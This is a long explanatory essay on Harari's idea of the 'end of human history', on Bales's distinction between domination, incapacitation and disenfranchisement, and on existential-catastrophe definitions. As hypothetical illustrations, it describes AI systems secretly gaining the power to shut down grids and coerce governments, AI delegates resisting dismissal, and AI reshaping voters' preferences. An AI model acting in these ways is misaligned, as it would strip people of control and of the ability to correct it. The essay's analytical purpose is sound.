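# The end of human history: what it would mean for humans to stop being the dominant decision-makers

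## What Harari meant by the end of human history

The "end of human history" refers to a possible future in which people survive but no longer decide how civilisation develops, because artificial intelligence (AI) systems do. Farms, cities and courts might keep working, but human choices would no longer determine most of what happens on Earth. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how bad this would be. Some consider it almost as bad as extinction, while others would accept it if the civilisation that followed were good enough.

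The phrase comes from Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem best known for *Sapiens*, his history of the human species. He used it in an essay for The Economist, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. He clarified what he meant: "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated part." Harari wrote the essay as a warning for newspaper readers and did not set out his premises in order, but it contains an argument that much of what he has said about AI since builds on.

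### The argument of the 2023 essay

Put in steps, it goes roughly as follows:

1. History is the interaction between human biology and human culture.
2. Almost all of culture consists of language.
3. AI systems can produce new culture in language, whereas earlier media could only spread what humans had produced.
4. So AI systems may come to produce the culture that shapes people's lives, and humans will then no longer set the course of history.

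Harari first defines history as the process through which cultural creations, such as religions and laws, shape biological needs and desires, such as those for food and sex. Everybody gets hungry, for example, but religious rules may determine who fasts and when. By this definition, whoever writes the religions and laws steers history, with or without an army. Much of the argument depends on this definition, and history can be defined in other ways.

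For the claim about language he gives examples. Nobody finds human rights in human DNA; people created them by telling stories and writing laws. Gods came from myths and scriptures. Money suits his case best, since more than 90% of it is now just information on computers, and it keeps its value because of the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell about it. (The word "almost" in step 2 has work to do. Cooking, dance and craft pass from person to person largely by showing.)

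In Harari's view, step 3 is where AI differs from the printing press and the radio. A language model can write a pamphlet as well as copy it, whereas a press could only copy what people had written.

None of this establishes step 4, because a machine's ability to write a scripture does not show that anybody will believe it. Plenty of human writing has changed nothing. One reason Harari expects people to take up what machines produce is intimacy. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong about the chatbot, but notes that he gave up a well-paid post for its sake, and asks what else people might do for a program they had grown attached to. He also expects people to rely on a single AI adviser, an "oracle", for their news and shopping, and so to stop consulting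 anything else. He adds that a person who debates with a bot online wastes their time trying to change its opinions, while the bot can keep adjusting its messages until one of them works.

The evidence here is one man, Lemoine, and the rest is forecast. This is enough to show that step 4 is possible, but not that it is likely. Harari claims only that it is possible, writing that we are "potentially" talking about the end of human history.

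### Does AI only recombine human material?

A natural objection to step 3 is that language models learn from human writing by predicting the next word, so everything they produce may be human culture rearranged. If so, people living with stories and laws written by AI would still be living in a culture inherited from humans.

Harari wrote in 2023 that AI will probably imitate its human prototypes at first and then move further from them each year, but he gave no argument for this prediction. He said more in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he addressed the complaint that AI is "just glorified autocomplete". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he asked his listeners to notice the next word that popped up in their minds and ask themselves where it had come from. Few people can answer that, and he concluded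 that human thinking may not be so different from next-word prediction.

This reply is weak. People's inability to tell where their words come from does not show whether a language model's words arise in a similar way. Even if the two processes were alike, that would show only that humans recombine too, and it would remain open whether humans or models ever produce anything new.

A better reply to the recombination objection draws on Harari's own account of social media. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview with the magazine Noema, he described the algorithms that choose what users see on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Their makers designed them to increase engagement. Posts that stirred hatred, fear and greed held attention best, so the algorithms spread them, though nobody had asked for that. Harari thinks this did very great damage to democracies, but the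 extent is disputed. These algorithms only selected among posts that people had written. If selection alone can change the course of politics, the argument doesn't need a claim as strong as step 3, and most of the worry remains even if the recombination objection is right about originality.

### From stories to decisions

Harari's emphasis later moved from authorship to decisions. He repeated his phrase at CogX, a technology festival in London, in September 2023, this time as "the end of the period dominated by human beings". *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he called AI the first tool in history that could make decisions by itself, whereas a human had decided to bomb Hiroshima. He also asked the audience to imagine that an alien species would reach Earth in five years. The aliens might be nice, and might cure cancer, but they would take from humans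 the power to control the world, and he said people would be terrified. The example separates being displaced from being harmed, which usually occur together in stories about machines. Harari relied on the audience to feel that displacement by kindly aliens would be bad, rather than arguing that it would be.

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Harari draws the same contrast with the line "AI isn't a tool—it's an agent", quoted in India Today NE's *Yuval Noah Harari Exposes Power and AI Nexus*. Developers use "AI agent" to mean a system that receives a goal and then chooses its own steps towards it, for instance by searching the web, running code or sending messages, with little supervision. Harari uses "agent" more loosely, for any system that learns, changes and makes decisions its makers did not foresee.

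In the Noema interview, Harari explained how such agents could gain power without a robot army, an image he finds misleading. His example was the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States, who on the savannah would be weaker than any lion, but who inside the American legal system is more powerful than all the lions in the world because they know how to use that system. He argued that AI systems, which he called "AI bureaucrats", gain power in the same way when people put them inside banks, armies, universities and hospitals to decide on loans, targets, admissions and treatment. Developers reply that they could always switch off a system that got out of hand. Harari compares this to pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution, though he accepts that it could work for a small fault in a single place.

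By 2026 he was talking mostly about humans losing the ability to understand the systems that control their lives. In an interview with The Economist that summer, he predicted that AI systems would run a financial system too complicated for any human to follow. He compared humans to cows and chickens, whose lives are already controlled by finance though they have no idea it exists. Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI* quotes him as saying, "This is likely to be our position in ten years". Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* reported that in October he called the danger "collective dementia" and put it ten or twenty years away. In 2023 he had guessed that humans would stay in control for another five, ten or thirty years. It is probably best not to rely on any of these dates.

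The cow comparison also treats failing to understand a system as the same thing as failing to control it. Airline passengers know little about jet engines and still choose where to fly, but they rely on other people who understand the engines and are responsible for them. Harari predicts that no human would be in that position in finance, so nobody could check whether the system was doing what people had asked of it. The comparison therefore holds only on the strong reading of his prediction, in which even the experts no longer understand finance.

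None of this requires visible disaster. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) is a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. A Romanian news report on the conversation, *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI*, describes a future in which cities function, businesses prosper and daily life looks normal, but the systems that govern it have become unintelligible. Harari separates this sharply from ordinary political evil. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying, "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human."

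In October 2026 the leading AI systems converse and translate fluently, write and test software on tasks that would take a skilled programmer many hours, and have produced new results in mathematics. Companies run them as agents, sometimes many at once. The systems still make mistakes that people have to catch, and people still own the companies, choose the aims of research and pass the laws. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that Harari told The Economist humans were still in control in 2026. He said AI would take over within ten years if the race to develop it continued at its present pace, which he did not regard as inevitable.

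### Fukuyama's "end of history"

Harari's phrase is easy to confuse with an older one. In 1989 the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama published an essay called "The End of History?" in the journal The National Interest. By history he meant, following Hegel, the long contest between rival ideas of how to organise a society. He argued that this contest was ending, with Western liberal democracy as "the final form of human government". Wars, elections and inventions would continue, but no other idea would seriously rival liberal democracy.

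Humans are still in charge in that picture, and the thesis is about what they will settle on, whereas Harari's claim is about who decides. Either could be true without the other. Liberal democracy could win everywhere without any machine gaining power, and AI systems could take over a world in which democracies and dictatorships were still in conflict. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, summarized Harari's version when it introduced a talk of his from October 2024. Its *Yuval Noah Harari* says that history will go on but may no longer be the story of people.

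### Earlier warnings and two public statements

The idea is much older than Harari's essay. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well, but he still called for war on the machines. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, told a Manchester audience in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a 1993 paper, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years,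 and that the human era would end shortly after.

All three assumed machines superior to humans. Harari's argument doesn't require that, because a system that is good with language and used inside the right institutions could displace human judgement without being better than humans at everything.

The worry became widely known in March 2023, a month before Harari's essay, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Harari signed the letter, as 444's *Harari* (2023) noted.

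The institute organised a second statement in October 2025, which Harari also signed. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed "safely and controllably". In the preamble, the signatories listed disempowerment, loss of control and human extinction among their concerns.

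Control was the subject of a rhetorical question in 2023 and a condition for lifting a ban in 2025, but neither text specifies who should have it. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed one company would be controllable, yet nearly everyone on Earth might still have no say in what it did. The demand for public support partly addresses this, but the public could consent once and then have nothing further to decide.

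### Alignment, moral patients and the long-term future

Researchers use "alignment" to mean the attempt to make an AI system's goals and behavior match what its makers intended. A system can be misaligned without anyone noticing. Alignment alone would not keep humanity in charge, because a perfectly aligned system serves whoever set its aims.

A moral patient is a being, such as a child, whose interests matter morally for its own sake. If AI systems could suffer or flourish, they would be moral patients too, and a future full of them might contain a great deal of value even if no human were in charge. Harari said at Davos that there was so far "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything". Philosophers who study machine minds tend to treat the question as more open, partly because they disagree about what would count as evidence.

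Many writers on this subject also hold some form of longtermism, the view that how the distant future goes is a major moral concern now. They argue mostly from the number of people affected. Civilisation could last for millions of years, so nearly everyone who will ever live may not have been born yet, and an event that permanently fixed who makes the decisions would affect all of them. Readers can be troubled by Harari's scenario without accepting longtermism, because he expects it within most of their lifetimes.

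## What it is to be the dominant decision-makers, and three ways to stop

Harari doesn't say what being in charge consists of, and people could stop being in charge in more than one way. A worker who has to obey a machine, a family that can no longer afford food, and a parliament whose laws have no effect have all lost power, but they have lost different things. Only the parliament's loss is close to what Harari means by the end of human history.

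### Power over people and power to do things

Political theorists mostly use "power" in one of two senses. Power-over is a relation between people. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A police officer who waves a driver into another lane has this kind of power. Power-to is an ability to act, whether or not it affects anyone else. A castaway who can fish and build a hut has a good deal of power-to but no power-over. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist who favoured this sense, noted that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able".

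The two senses are hard to keep apart because getting people to do things is itself an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) records a long dispute between theorists who treat power-over as a kind of power-to and others, including Pitkin, who think the two concepts are different.

Either way, nobody can gain power over others unless those others become subject to it, whereas many people can gain power-to at once. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) gives the example of a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The researcher grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. AI systems could therefore become hugely capable without taking anything from humans. Whether they would do so is a separate and largely empirical question.

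Humans have a great deal of both kinds of power. They have dammed rivers and wiped out smallpox, and they control the lives of cattle, dogs and many other animals. Roughly speaking, they are the dominant decision-makers because more of what happens on Earth depends on their choices than on those of anything else. Even the large effect that cattle have on the land depends on people, who decide how many cattle there are.

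### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales separates three forms that human disempowerment could take.

Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power over what one does, whether or not the other ever uses it. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it matters whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it. (Why domination would be wrong is a further question.)

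Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing everyday life. Such a life requires being able to get food and shelter, form friendships and find something worth doing.

Disenfranchisement means that humans as a species lose "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation, and that AI systems play the main part in those decisions instead.

Each of these can occur without the other two. Suppose an AI system secretly gained the ability to shut down any country's electricity grid, and so could force any government to obey it, but never threatened to do so. Everyone would be dominated, though their lives would not change and their elections would still decide who governed them. Bales accepts that some readers will deny that unused power disempowers anyone. Those readers would need an example in which the system gave a few illegitimate orders.

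Incapacitation could occur on its own if, for example, AI systems bought so much farmland and electricity that millions of people could no longer afford to eat properly or heat their homes. No system would be telling those people what to do. Governments could still tax the systems or break up their holdings, so humans as a species would have a say in what happened next, even if they used it badly.

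The example of disenfranchisement alone comes from Bales. In it, humans control most of Earth's resources, run their own flourishing society and take no orders from machines, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there in which humans have no say.

### Why disenfranchisement is the form that matters here

Human history already contains many cases of domination and incapacitation. Slave-owners held illegitimate power over millions of people, and famines destroyed the everyday lives of millions more. These were among the worst things in human history, but they did not end it, because humans went on shaping what came afterwards. Disenfranchisement is different because humans no longer shape what happens next.

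Bales defines human dominance very broadly. Humanity is fully disenfranchised only if no process in which humans play a central role settles the course of civilisation, whether that process is a democratic consultation of humanity or the whims of a single dictator. A world run by a council of generals, a church or the shareholders of one company would therefore not count as full disenfranchisement, even if most people in it had no political power. Harari's remark that fascism is still human relies on the same distinction.

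The word "disenfranchise" is slightly misleading, since it ordinarily means taking away people's right to vote. In Bales's sense, humans could keep all their votes and still be disenfranchised if those votes no longer influenced anything important. He also treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, so it need not happen in any particular year. Judging how far it has gone in a given case requires a way to distinguish influence from the mere right to take part.

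### Holding votes and changing outcomes

*Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) uses a famous example from the mathematics of voting. Three voters, who can be thought of as shareholders in a company, hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a voter's power by counting the winning combinations of voters in which that voter is critical. A voter is critical when the motion would fail if they left the combination.

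| Voters in favour | Total votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | only the 50 |

There are no other winning combinations, because 49 and 1 make only 50. The shareholder with 50 votes is therefore critical three times and the other two once each, so 49 votes carry no more power than one. Each of the smaller shareholders can only give the largest the extra support it needs when the other refuses.

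If the largest shareholder buys the single vote, the holdings become 51 and 49, and the shareholder with 51 can pass anything alone. The shareholder with 49 is never critical, so has zero power. *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance*, a set of HKUST lecture notes, calls a voter who can win alone a "dictator" and all the others "dummies". The dummy in this company still owns nearly half the shares, attends the meetings, and may even be on the winning side every time.

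Something like this has happened to real governments. Leech and Leech's *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions* describes the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972, when it had six members. It took most decisions unanimously but some by weighted vote, with 12 votes needed to pass a measure. France, Italy and West Germany had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. For Luxembourg's vote to matter, the other members' votes in favour had to total exactly 11, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. Luxembourg was a sovereign state and a voting member, but it could never change the result of a weighted vote, though it could block any decision that required unanimity. Moravian University's teaching materials contain a milder case from Scotland, where the Liberal Democrats had 14 more representatives than the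 Scottish Greens but the same Banzhaf power.

A voter can also be powerless when no other voter is a dictator. Leech and Leech worked out what would happen if the Nordic and Baltic countries, which share a director at the International Monetary Fund, voted formally among themselves. Estonia's 920 votes could never change the result, even though no country in the group had a majority. Humans might similarly lose their influence to many AI systems, even if no single system ran the world.

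The index is of limited use for AI because it depends only on the voting rules and treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. It ignores persuasion and expertise, so an adviser with no votes scores zero even if the largest shareholder does whatever she recommends. AI systems have no votes in any parliament, so they would also score zero, however many ministers relied on them. The question behind the count is still useful, which is whether the result would have been different if a given party had chosen differently.

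### Humans who sign everything

Suppose an AI system drafts every decision in a ministry, and a human official has to sign each one. In ten years she has signed every draft unchanged. This doesn't establish that she has no power, since the drafts may all have been good. Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, has described power as "a potentiality that may never be actualized". Whether she has power depends on what would have happened if she had refused to sign.

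In some cases, a decision formally requires someone's approval, but refusing it would change very little. Every Act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, which no monarch has refused since Queen Anne in 1708. If the king refused a bill today, there would be a constitutional crisis, and Parliament would very probably get its law in the end. His position is close to that of a shareholder who holds 49 votes when another holds 51.

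The official may be better placed than the king, because her refusal would actually stop the draft. But suppose she gets 400 files in an eight-hour day. She then has little more than a minute for each, which is too short to tell the good drafts from the bad ones. If she did refuse some, her choice of which to refuse would be close to random. Her refusals would affect the results, but they wouldn't reflect what she wanted or believed, so she couldn't use her veto for a purpose.

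It also matters what happens after she refuses a draft. If it goes back to the same system for rewriting, she can delay the system's proposals but can't replace them with her own. Another official, with time to read, colleagues who could write an alternative and a minister who would back her, might sign every draft for ten years and still have a lot of influence. The two officials' records would look the same, which is one reason it may be hard to notice humans becoming disenfranchised.

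### The coach and the delegate

Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach from the American philosopher Amy Allen. The coach decides how the players train and who plays in which position. But the players consent to this, and the coach does it to improve their skills and further their careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach had disempowered them.

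Whether an AI system could be like the coach depends on what made the coach's power acceptable. One view is that power must be used for the purpose of benefiting the people under it. Another is that it only has to benefit them, whatever its purpose. An AI system that paid people well to work for its own purposes would meet only the second condition. Bales thinks people in this position would still be dominated, though one would have to weigh that harm against the good wages.

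The coach example is less helpful with disenfranchisement. Consent may make the difference between a coach and a bully, but people can also consent to losing their influence over the future. If everyone on Earth freely agreed to hand all major decisions to a well-meaning AI system and could never take them back, humans would have lost that influence. The basketball players keep theirs because they can complain to the club or leave.

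Humans could delegate decisions on a very large scale and stay in charge, as long as they could recall the delegate. A company's board may make no operating decisions for years because its chief executive makes them. The company's course still depends on what the board wants, since a chief executive who ignored its wishes could expect to lose the job. If AI systems stood in the same relation to humanity, they could make nearly every decision without disenfranchising anyone.

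But that holds only as long as a recall would work, and people could keep the right of recall on paper after it had stopped working in practice. The delegate might resist dismissal. A country might be unable to dismiss the only system that could run its electricity grid. Or people, like the official with 400 files, might have no idea whether the delegate had earned dismissal.

The system that secretly controls the grids is the same case with the roles reversed. Governments make all the decisions, but the AI system could overturn any of them, so the humans are the delegates. Their choices affect what happens only within the range that the system permits. They have lost very little influence if the system would intervene only to prevent a nuclear war. But if it would intervene whenever it disapproved of a tax rate, they have lost most of their influence, even if it currently accepts every tax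 rate on Earth.

In an odder case, a delegate follows its instructions faithfully but can no longer receive new ones. Bales mentions in a footnote that humans might draw up a plan for AI systems to carry out after humanity had died out, and that this would "in a sense" be humanity directing civilisation. The same plan could be carried out with people still alive. The generation that wrote it would have enormous influence, but since their grandchildren would have none, it seems right to say that they had been disenfranchised, as much by their grandparents as by the machines.

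### When AI shapes what people want

Lukes is best known for arguing that the powerful can get their way by shaping what other people want, so that no open conflict arises. AI systems might do this to humans. People would still vote and buy things, and their choices would make a real difference, but AI systems would have formed the preferences behind those choices. Bales says this would not be disenfranchisement, though it would raise similar issues.

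That is easy to accept when the influence is partial. Parents, priests and advertisers all shape what people want, and nobody concludes that those people make no decisions.

It is much less convincing in the extreme case. Imagine a system that can persuade voters to support any policy and does so whenever it has a preference. Every law would still follow from a human vote, and a different vote would have produced a different law. But if the system's aims changed, the votes would change too, and voters could do nothing to change those aims. Apart from people feeling better about it, this would be hard to distinguish in practice from a world in which the system wrote the laws itself.

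It therefore seems better to count the extreme case as disenfranchisement and weaker influence as a partial loss. Much of Harari's argument about stories and intimacy concerns this kind of influence, so a definition that left it out would miss much of what worries him.

### Keeping Earth but not the galaxy

In Bales's galaxy case, humans can lose power over parts of the galaxy they have never controlled. This is because the words "would otherwise have" compare their influence with what they would have had if the AI systems had not taken over, rather than with what they had before. Humans have lost nearly everything they might have shaped if they would have spread across the Milky Way, but much less if they would have stayed at home. Nobody knows which they would have done, so it is hard to say how far the humans in this example are disenfranchised.

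Bales leaves it partly open whether to call the case disempowerment. He thinks the word is more reasonable insofar as the outcome is undesirable, and one consideration is whether the AI systems build a morally good civilisation. He also describes a version in which humans and AI systems share one society and the AI systems have most of the control because they are more numerous. He thinks this arrangement might be just once it existed if the AI systems were moral patients, but it would not follow that people should choose to create it.

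Harari's phrase is mostly about Earth, where the humans in the galaxy case would be in charge. They would be in roughly the position of Icelanders today, who run Iceland but have very little say in how the rest of the world develops. Human history would continue, as Icelandic history has, but it would no longer be the main history.

### A dictator served by machines

A human dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI systems would leave almost everyone else powerless. The dictator would dominate them, and might incapacitate them too. By Bales's definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still be deciding. That may be little comfort to the people living under the dictator, since disenfranchisement is only one of the ways things could go wrong.

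The case is also less stable than it looks. A dictator has limited time and would have to leave most decisions to the AI systems, which would also supply most of the information. Over time the dictator could end up like the later Merovingian kings of the Franks, who kept the throne while their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, governed. In 751 one of those officials, Pepin, took the crown as well, which made little difference to who ran the kingdom. Holding the title therefore doesn't show that a human dictator still makes the decisions, and the same test as before is needed to find out.

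### Rich, poor and disempowered

The term "human disempowerment" covers futures that most people would regard very differently. In one, humans receive less than 1% of the world's income, but that is still enough for a high standard of living, and AI systems generally treat them well. In another, humans live in permanent poverty and oppression. An argument that disempowerment is likely may show only that some future in this range is likely, so readers who picture the oppressed humans will draw a much gloomier conclusion than the argument supports.

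Of Bales's three forms, the oppressed humans suffer domination and incapacitation, and almost certainly disenfranchisement. The comfortable humans are not incapacitated, but we can't tell from the description whether they are dominated, which depends on what the AI systems could do to them. Nor can we tell whether they are disenfranchised, because people can have much more influence than their share of income suggests. A parliament, for example, can tax and regulate companies that are far richer than its members. If the comfortable humans still made the laws, and the AI systems had to obey them, they might control a great deal despite their 1% share. If they merely lived off payments that the systems chose to make, they would be disenfranchised however large the payments were.

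### Has humanity ever decided anything?

So far the argument has assumed that humans have an influence over civilisation that they could lose. One might object that humanity has never decided anything. Nobody voted for farming or the Industrial Revolution, and nobody chose climate change. Civilisation resulted from competition between states, market prices, plagues and droughts. If humanity never controlled the course of civilisation, it makes little sense to worry about AI systems taking that control away.

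Disenfranchisement doesn't require that humanity ever acted as a single agent, though the objection is right that it never has. Bales speaks of whatever influence humans would otherwise have, which might be modest, and he includes any process in which humans play a central role. Markets and states are such processes. A bakery stays open because people want bread and are willing to work there. A king who wanted a war needed men to fight and peasants to feed them, and kings who asked for too much sometimes lost their thrones. These people did not agree on where civilisation should go, and most of them never thought about it, but it would have gone somewhere else if they had wanted other things.

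Chance fits the same pattern. Nobody chose the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. But its consequences depended on what the survivors did. Labour was scarce, so English workers asked for higher wages, and in 1351 Parliament passed a law to hold wages down. Landlords who needed workers often paid more anyway.

Outcomes have depended on many things besides humans. Medieval armies depended on horses, and commanders planned their campaigns around the horses' need for grass. The horses were still not decision-makers. People met their needs because they had uses for them, and stopped keeping most of them when engines did the job better. Humans have been different because civilisation has responded to their choices as well as their needs, including their choices about which needs to meet and whose. If AI systems fed and housed people because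 it suited the systems, the future would still depend on human needs, but in the way that a cavalry campaign depended on its horses' need for grass.

The objection has some force against the more romantic versions of the worry. The influence humans stand to lose is scattered and very unequal, and most people who have ever lived had hardly any of it individually. An enslaved person in ancient Rome had less say in the course of civilisation than a comfortable citizen of an AI-run world might have. But the enslaved person's masters were human, and so were the people who later abolished slavery. As long as humans made the decisions, other humans could argue with them, outvote them, strike against them or overthrow them, and those efforts quite often worked.

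## Existential catastrophe with humans still alive

Losing influence over civilisation would be an enormous change for humans, but that alone wouldn't make it bad. Researchers who study the worst things that could happen to humanity usually ask whether an outcome would be an "existential catastrophe", roughly an event that ruins the long-term future. Extinction is the standard example, but the term also covers some futures in which billions of people are still alive. Many writers on AI include human disempowerment among these futures.

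### Bostrom's four classes

The best-known definition of an existential catastrophe comes from Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), he defines it as either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A change that killed no one would therefore qualify if it permanently ruined the future. A war that killed most people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt civilisation.

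He sorts these events into four classes according to whether civilisation reaches "technological maturity", meaning levels of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Human disenfranchisement could occur in three of the four.

| Class | What happens | How AI control could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out before technological maturity | It can't, if people survive |
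| Permanent stagnation | Intelligent life survives but never reaches maturity | AI systems block new technology for good |
| Flawed realisation | It reaches maturity, but wastes most of the achievable value and can't put this right | AI systems use mature technology for worthless ends |
| Subsequent ruination | It reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them | Humans run a good, advanced civilisation and then lose it to AI systems |

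Disenfranchisement fits most naturally under Bostrom's category of flawed realisation, and one of his examples comes close to it. In that example, machines that are not conscious replace biological intelligence, and the resulting civilisation is rich and capable but contains nobody who can enjoy the wealth. He also describes civilisations that start well but are bound to degenerate, for instance because rival groups of machines compete until little of value is left.

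An observer could identify extinction or stagnation without any view about what is valuable, but identifying flawed realisation requires judging how much of the achievable value a civilisation has wasted. Whether an advanced civilisation run by AI systems would be a catastrophe is therefore partly an ethical question that better forecasting alone can't answer. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of this field, argues that abstract definitions often hide moral assumptions. This criticism is unfair to Bostrom, who points out that the classification requires a value judgement, but reasonable for anyone who lists AI control as a catastrophe without making one.

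### Ord's three outcomes

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This can happen through extinction, through an unrecoverable collapse in which people survive without civilisation, or through an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation remains but in "a terrible form, with little or no value". Disenfranchisement, if it were a catastrophe at all, would normally be a dystopia, because civilisation would continue with AI systems running it.

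Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The dystopia page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, gives examples of each type. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society whose two rules require everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to help kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the rules, but each obeys because the others would kill them otherwise. In an enforced dystopia, such as the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants want the system. The page's example is Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, which might insist that their lives were worth living.

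Disenfranchisement could take any of these forms. Companies and governments might each hand decisions to AI systems only because their rivals had, producing a result nobody wants. A small group might impose it, or most people might be content with it, as they could well be in the future Harari describes. The label also depends on whether the AI systems count among the inhabitants. A world that every human hated but trillions of AI systems wanted would change from undesired to desired if the AI systems were counted.

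### The missing premise about value

Neither definition mentions human control, which readers can easily miss because both authors write about "humanity". Bostrom uses that word for all intelligent life that originated on Earth. He sees no reason why membership of a biological species should match what people have reason to value, and he thinks it could be very desirable for humans to change into something else. He even suggests that permanently ruling out such a change might be an existential catastrophe, which would mean that keeping humans in charge forever exactly as they are now could be one too.

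Ord also uses "humanity" to mean more than the human species. In a passage quoted in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he says that if people "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word should include them. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons, as most adults can but babies cannot yet. Ord's definition therefore seems narrower than Bostrom's. Bostrom's appears to include even unconscious machines, since he treats a world of such machines as a flawed form of maturity and not as extinction.

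The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking why human extinction would be so bad. She answers that humans are unusually intelligent and unusually sentient, so their replacement by an artificial successor with both properties need not be a catastrophe. She adds that even replacement by a successor without sentience need not be catastrophic if that successor created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

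The argument from loss of control to existential catastrophe therefore needs at least two premises:

1. AI systems will permanently take over the decisions that shape civilisation.
2. A civilisation that they direct will contain far less of value than humans could otherwise have expected.
3. So their takeover will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, sets out a six-premise argument about misaligned AI systems. He treats the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise, and accepts that readers could reject it if they were optimistic about what the systems would create.

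Other writers implicitly assume the second premise in how they use their terms. In *Better Futures*, a collection of essays from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill (2025) divides the task of improving the future into "Surviving" and "Flourishing". He defines survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value, and gives permanent disempowerment as an example of failing to survive. Yet in another essay in the collection, he and Fin Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems might reach a near-best future if the systems found the right moral view and acted on it. Humans in that society would be disempowered, but by MacAskill's definition they would also have survived.

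Uncertainty could replace the second premise for some people. Bostrom argues that if people are unsure whether something would be bad, but are sure it would not be good, they have reason to avoid it. He gives the example of a loss of biodiversity that has no other effects. The argument works for someone who thinks AI control would be either worthless or neutral. But someone who thinks AI systems might govern better than humans can't rule out that the change would be good, so they would have to compare the possible gain with the possible loss.

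### Two meanings of "potential"

Even if everyone agreed about which futures are valuable, it would still be unclear what it means to destroy humanity's potential. Ord deliberately doesn't settle this, though he mentions that potential could be measured by the best future still available. Carlsmith explains in a note that this measure is unsatisfactory because a very good future can remain "open" to a totalitarian regime or to AI systems, in the sense that they could choose it if they wanted to, even if they almost certainly never will. He compares this to the way that jumping out of a window is open to him.

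Suppose the best reachable future is worth 100 and the only alternative is worth nothing. While humans are in charge, they have a 50% chance of reaching the best future. Then AI systems take over, and the chance that they will build that future is only 1%. If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, it stays at 100 after the takeover, so humanity has lost none of it. If potential means expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability, it falls from 50 to 1.

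Measuring humanity's potential by its expected value comes closer to what worries people than measuring it by the best possible future. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. It would be strange if that small chance kept the dictatorship from being an existential catastrophe. She also notes that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble everyone, atom by atom. Anyone who measured potential by the best possible future might then have to say that extinction destroyed none of it.

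Ord also mentions measuring potential by the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that policy. After an AI takeover, the measure also depends on who counts as "humanity". If only humans count, their best policy might achieve very little, so the loss of potential would be large. If the AI systems count too, as Ord's broad usage may require, the best policy for humans and AI systems together would be to build the best future, so the takeover would again leave potential unchanged.

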